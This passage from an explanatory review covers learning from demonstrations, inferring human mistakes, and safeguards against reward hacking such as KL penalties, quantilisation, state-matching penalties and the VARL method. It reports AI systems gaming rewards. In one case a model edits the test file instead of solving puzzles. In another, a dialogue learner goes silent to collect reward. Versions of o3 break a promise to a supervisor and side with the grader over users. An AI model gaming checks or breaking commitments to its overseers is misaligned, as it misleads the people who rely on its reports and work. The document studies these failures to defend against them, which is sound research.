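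In one simulation, the user had to steer an object to a target but behaved as if inertia didn't exist, so the object swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred this mistaken belief. In another simulation, the user had mixed up the control buttons. Ordinary IRL inferred the wrong goals from the user's behaviour, but it inferred accurate ones once it accounted for the mix-up.

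Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, with nine possible landing sites. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Their unassisted play best matched a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. This fits the observation that people seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed.

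A program helped the players by using the slower version to predict where they expected each action to lead. It then chose the real action that would come closest to that result, without being told which landing site the player was aiming for. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

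The study is small, and it supports the inferred beliefs only indirectly, since nobody can directly observe what a player believes about the game's physics. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier for everyone. The model that assisted each player came from earlier players' games, so the results are stronger evidence of a mistake that many people share than of the method's ability to identify one person's beliefs.

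### How the expert plans

An expert with correct beliefs can still plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is flawed in the right way, which limits what a learner can infer about bad planning. They also show that, for any policy the learner chooses, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would make that policy lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice could. They argue that people can judge each other's mistakes because they share assumptions about what is reasonable. But those assumptions vary, and in one experiment the paper cites, people disagreed about which choice was rational.

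Demonstrations on a task with a known reward show how a person planned for that reward in that environment, but not how they would plan with a different reward or environment. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They first train a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict the person's actions from a map and a reward. They then keep the network fixed and, on new tasks, adjust the reward until the network's predictions match what the person did.

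They tested this with simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, using 7,000 tasks with known rewards and 1,000 with unknown ones. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would work, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes picked worse actions. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it planned with the inferred reward. The last column shows the results when the neural network is replaced with an exact planning algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator.

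| Demonstrator | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Noisy planner assumed | Optimal planner assumed | Exact optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 86.9 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Optimal but noisy | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
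| Tempted and noisy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner from known rewards gained about 10 points over assuming a noisy planner and 22 over assuming an optimal one. Knowing the rewards contributed much less. A version without them came within about 3 points by starting from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusting the planner and the rewards together. That version did better on some demonstrators, probably because most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

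Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%. The exact algorithm also did very well with an overconfident demonstrator, even though its assumption was wrong. But it failed badly with most noisy demonstrators, so its average was well below the learned planner's. The experiment involved no real people, and it would be hard to collect 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards from one person.

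### Choosing tasks that separate the explanations

All these methods can mistake the cause of a detour, because a rule, a false belief and a planning error can explain a single detour equally well. More recordings of the same delivery don't help if each explanation predicts another detour. The learner, or its designer, has to find a task for which the explanations predict different behavior.

For the courier, one such task is to show the driver a map with the short road on it and ask for five more deliveries. The probability of five more detours is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, if the driver hadn't known about the road, and 100% if a rule forbids it. A new shortcut that avoids the square could then distinguish a driver who obeys a rule from one who takes the same main roads out of habit.

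How others respond to the expert can also reveal the expert's limits. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a robot's physical constraints from recordings of it working with a second robot. In a test with two mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. With two fixed arms, using both robots' behaviour roughly halved the error compared with watching only the constrained one, because the second robot had to adjust to its partner's limits.

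*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to infer a reward by letting the learner choose the dynamics under which it watches the expert. It builds on proofs that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove the ambiguity about the reward. The same idea could help with the driver and the tree. The first car's recordings never show it driving towards the tree at 20 metres per second from less than 40 metres away. A car with better brakes, able to stop from that speed within 25 metres, might do so safely from 30 metres away. That would show that the first driver was keeping within the limits of the brakes, not following a rule about that stretch of ground.

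## What if the known reward is wrong or incomplete?

The known reward gives the courier 5 points for driving through the market square and 3 for taking the expert's detour, so the short road counts as an improvement of 2 points. But suppose the square is full of pedestrians, and the company would give up 4 points per trip to keep vans away from them. Nobody wrote this into the reward because no driver ever went that way. With it included, the short road is worth 5 − 4 = 1 point and the detour is still worth 3. The learner has raised its score under the known reward by abandoning the detour, which the expert was right to take.

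A proxy reward is one that the learner can compute and optimise but that differs from what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy through behaviour the designer did not want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to circle in a boat-racing game, hitting the same boost repeatedly without ever finishing the race.

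### When optimisation breaks a good proxy

A designer usually picks a proxy that works for ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a base policy, such as an expert or a clone of one, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the courier that earns 1 instead of 3 is reward hacking.

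In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic. The true goal is to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short travel times when people drive normally. The cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic data did not show that the proxy would fail there.

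Most methods that combine rewards with demonstrations don't protect against errors in the reward. Carey points out that DQfD and the Q-filter weren't designed to do so and can lead to arbitrarily large losses, because the learner may still choose actions that the expert never takes. The Q-filter can even turn off imitation where the proxy reward overrates the learner's actions.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If the courier's designer was thinking only of towns without a market, the learner can't tell from the stated reward how bad it is to cross one. A cautious learner would then consider several possible penalties and go around the square. This method applies the Bayesian reasoning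 used to infer unstated rules, but to the designer instead of the expert. The next three safeguards keep the stated reward and use the expert's behaviour to limit the damage from its errors.

### A penalty for departing from the expert

The KL penalty, which can also save practice, is the standard safeguard for language models. If β is the weight of the penalty and π₀ the reference policy, often a clone of an expert, the best policy is, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows,

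π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where x is a whole answer or trip, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the courier's reward gives 10 points as soon as the driver marks the parcel as delivered, which the driver can do without leaving the depot. The expert's detour scores 3 points, so this cheat has a 7-point advantage. If the clone cheats on one trip in 1,000 and otherwise takes the detour, that advantage multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(7/β). The courier then cheats on about 3% of trips with β = 2, 52% with β = 1, and 99.9% with β = 0.5.

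The penalty doesn't distinguish a hack from a real improvement. If the clone took a better new route on one trip in 1,000, and that route also earned 10 points, it would become exactly as common as the cheat. A β large enough to suppress rare hacks therefore also suppresses rare improvements.

### Sampling from the expert's best attempts

Quantilisation limits the learner to things the expert might do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces this idea of its researcher Jessica Taylor with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser works as follows:

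1. Rank everything the expert might do by proxy reward.
2. Keep the top fraction q, measured by how often the expert does each thing.
3. Pick at random from what remains, in the expert's own proportions.

With q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q approaches 0 it becomes optimisation over the things the expert sometimes does. If D(a) is the probability that the expert does a, the quantiliser does it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm h(a) ≥ 0 that the proxy overlooks, this gives

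E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a) = E_D[h] / q,

where Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of doing a. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expert's.

Suppose one expert trip in 1,000 causes a hidden harm of 20 points, for example because the driver marks the parcel as delivered at the depot and the customer never gets it. The expert's average harm is then 0.02 points per trip. The table shows the trade-off for made-up but consistent average returns.

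| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy return | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

A moderate q is best here. In the last row, the quantiliser keeps only the cheating trips, so the worst case really happens.

According to Taylor's results, as Carey restates them, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilising if the proxy can overlook harms but only a limited amount of good. The guarantee fails if the overlooked good has no limit. Suppose the expert helps customers carry their parcels on slow trips, a hidden benefit of 20 points, and blocks an ambulance entrance on fast trips, a hidden harm of 20. If half the trips are slow and half are fast, the hidden effects average zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 keeps only the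 fast trips and causes 20 points of harm on each one. Carey proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited.

Carey tested quantilisation by cloning the highest-scoring recordings of three tasks. In the first, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. In the second, the proxy was the score in a pinball game. A player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey assumed the designer did not want. In the third, a car had to reach the top of a hill, but the proxy rewarded its distance to the right.

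Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the proxy in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilisers. Compared with plain cloning, quantilisation did substantially better in the hopping task when it kept the top 1% of recordings, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. That guarantee assumes exact sampling from the expert's behaviour, but a clone of the best tenth of the 380 recorded games learns from only 38 games.

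### Matching the states the expert visits

A learner can stay close to the expert at every step and still reach states the expert would never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with simulated diabetes patients. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the learner gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Because each dose looks normal, a KL penalty on the actions stays small even as the patients' blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

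They therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, written ρ_π for the learner and ρ_E for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = E_π[ρ_π(s, a)/ρ_E(s, a) − 1],

where the average is over the learner's own visits. If the learner spends half its time in a situation that takes up only a thousandth of the expert's, χ² is about 249. The KL divergence is only 2.8 in this case, so χ² reacts much more strongly to situations that the expert rarely gets into.

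Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let G̃ and G be the learner's gains over the base policy in average proxy reward and average true reward per step, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

G ≥ (1/c) (G̃ − √((1 − c²) χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the expert. The designer can therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training, using a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker.

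Like POfD, the method estimates the divergence with a discriminator. The table shows true returns (higher is better), with traffic and blood sugar figures in thousands. In the tomato task, a robot has to water plants but can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

| Task | Base policy | No safeguard | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
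|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a safeguard, optimisation made every result much worse than the base policy's. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage but barely improved results in the pandemic and blood sugar tasks. Matching states and actions improved results in all four tasks. However, these results use the best weight for each type of penalty, judged by the true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The correlation c is also unknown in practice, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive lower bound.

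For a language model that writes a single answer, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In a test with a reward model trained on human preferences, training with the χ² penalty gave a score of 16.94 and training with the KL penalty gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The gap between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the variation between training runs.

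### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet their true value is no higher than the reference policy's.

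For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. If a learner raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by roughly 10 points or more. For t = 1,000, the learner exploits these errors 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. For t = 1,000,000, it exploits them once in 100,000 attempts, at a divergence of 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when the errors are larger. If the tail is light instead, so that the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 10 for both values of t.

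Kwa and colleagues add that measuring KL over visited states doesn't help. Unlike KL, the χ² divergence grows in this example, from about 100,000 to 100 million as t increases. But an error with an even heavier tail can have infinite variance, and then the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses the proxy's standard deviation, no longer applies.

Quantilisation also loses its benefit in the limit. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including that the error is independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues proved that as the proxy-score cutoff rises, the average true value of the selected attempts approaches the reference policy's average. This happens because nearly all of them score highly due to the error.

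They give several reasons why this may not happen in practice. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In their tests, two open reward models for language appeared to have light tails. The highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence to gain less than 0.03 points. The problem also doesn't arise when the reward has an upper and lower limit, as with any checker that gives only 0 or 1.

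However, limiting the reward can introduce a new error. If a trading program's rewards are capped, it may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Light-tailed errors also guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely for real reward models.

### What a clone can't rule out

The penalty usually measures the learner's distance from a clone of the expert, because nobody can write down the expert's own policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution undermines the safeguard. A clone has to give some probability to actions the expert would never take, because it can't rule them out. A learner that copies the clone exactly therefore has zero KL divergence from the clone but infinite KL divergence from the expert.

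More data doesn't solve this in new situations. For example, one theory might be that the expert always drives carefully, and another that the expert drives carefully until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises the reward. If it has never snowed, both theories fit the recordings equally well, however many there are. An ideal Bayesian imitator favours the first only because it is simpler. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator assigns it a probability 2²⁰, or about a million, times lower. When it snows, the learner can switch to maximising the reward, which adds a one-off amount of about ln(2²⁰) ≈ 14 nats to the KL divergence.

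Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The penalty for switching depends on how simple the reward and the new event are, but not directly on the amount of training data. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complicated, but extremely slowly, so a designer can never loosen the penalty much.

They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. A learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The learner had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of a penalty. It used most of this budget early to switch to saying nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reliable 0.5 out of 1 per reply. Once both sides were silent,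 staying silent used very little of the budget.

A budget of 10 allows the learner to always choose an outcome that the reference policy produces only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model above the learner in 85% of cases with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

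The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every theory of the expert that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these theories gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it never gives an action more probability than the expert would, so a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the expert.

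Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and it needs a person on call, although less and less often. It may also prevent some superhuman performance. The objection is limited too, because the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. In their experiment, the learner exploited a simple pattern, but the pattern's simplicity did not come from maximising the reward, whereas in the theory it does.

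### Correct answers, reached in the wrong way

For language models, the known reward often covers only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what RLVR does to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They cut the reasoning short at various points to see whether the answer changed. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the remaining text to a second model, with and without the question, to see whether it reached the same conclusion both times.

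RLVR generally improved accuracy, but across 40 tasks with a 3B model, the reasoning became less important to the answer in 19 tasks and less sufficient for the second model to reach the answer in 17. On many tasks, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it started to reason. Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR largely corrected both problems. Adding rewards for the importance and sufficiency of the reasoning also worked, without any demonstrations.

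Damani and colleagues use demonstrations to reward the qualities that a checker misses. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), trains a discriminator alongside the model to tell its answers from the demonstrations. For problem x and answer y, the reward is

R(x, y) = C(x, y) · D(φ(y), x).

C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and φ selects which features of the answer the discriminator receives. InfoGAIL added a known penalty to an imitation reward, whereas VARL multiplies the imitation reward by the result of the check, so a wrong answer gets zero reward however closely it resembles the expert's. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't simply learn to detect mistakes.

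The first experiment was on fixing faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as RLVR alone did. But the RLVR model tended to rewrite whole programs, even though it was instructed not to, while the VARL model made small changes much like those of human programmers. SFT and a version of VARL without the checker also produced small changes, but barely improved accuracy. It is easier to see from a demonstration that a repair is small than to see why it works.

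In the second experiment, a model wrote stories, and another language model acted as the checker by comparing them with human stories. A different, stronger judge assessed the results. VARL raised the share of comparisons the model won from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. The VARL stories were more varied and closer to human writing. The discriminator in this experiment received only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When it received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and training became unstable.

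The third experiment used a deliberately flawed checker. The model received an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that tests the solution in another, and had to return both. It could pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the test. Damani and colleagues measured hacking as the pass rate with the returned test minus the pass rate with the original. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and 10% of them hacked the test.

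With RLVR alone, the model edited the test instead of solving the puzzles. Hacking stayed above 96% even when training started from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations and with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. With VARL, hacking fell to 1% and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a checker it couldn't edit.

Hacking became more common early in VARL training, around step 30, before it nearly disappeared. Damani and colleagues suspect that the discriminator had learned to recognise hacks as typical of the model. An ideal discriminator gives an answer the probability ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ and π are the shares of such answers among the demonstrations and the model's passing answers. If a tenth of the demonstrations and all of the model's passing answers are hacks, a hack earns 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09, while a real solution earns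 almost 1. A genuine attempt then earns more on average than a hack, even if it succeeds only one time in ten. The demonstrations therefore needn't be perfect, as long as hacks are rare among them. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked much worse on this task, because a hack still earned credit for passing.

Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token. A hacked answer can stay close to the reference model by reusing many ordinary phrases. The penalties they tried were also very weak. By the formula for the best policy, a coefficient of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a much stronger penalty would have done, although such a penalty would also have held back real solutions.

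Damani and colleagues don't claim that their method always prevents reward hacking. Training against a discriminator tends to be unstable, and they reduced this instability but didn't eliminate it. Their results depend on which features the discriminator is given, and they leave small sets of demonstrations and noisier checkers to future work. Like the critic that Cai and colleagues trained, the discriminator can lower the reward for a better answer that no expert would write. But if other people have to maintain a program, its designer may want to favor the usual style.

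### Learning to please the grader

A learner may also come to pursue the grader's approval itself, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Unlike a reward hacker, a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect by watching what a model does.

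The test changes what a model believes about its grader. It fine-tunes two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users or developers prefer another. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes, so they contain no model behaviour to copy. If both copies write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model is putting the grader's preferences above those of the users or developers.

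Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then was given a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24%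 of the time, respectively.

The method also identified models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to hack their tests. The grader's influence on one style choice, averaged over three comparisons, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in another. The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

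This kind of learner could weaken the protection that demonstrations offer. In VARL, the discriminator is part of the grader. A model that imitates the demonstrations only to satisfy the discriminator may stop once it believes that nobody is comparing its work with them. Damani and colleagues measured how often their models hacked the reward, but did not test whether the models would have behaved differently if they had believed the reward had changed.
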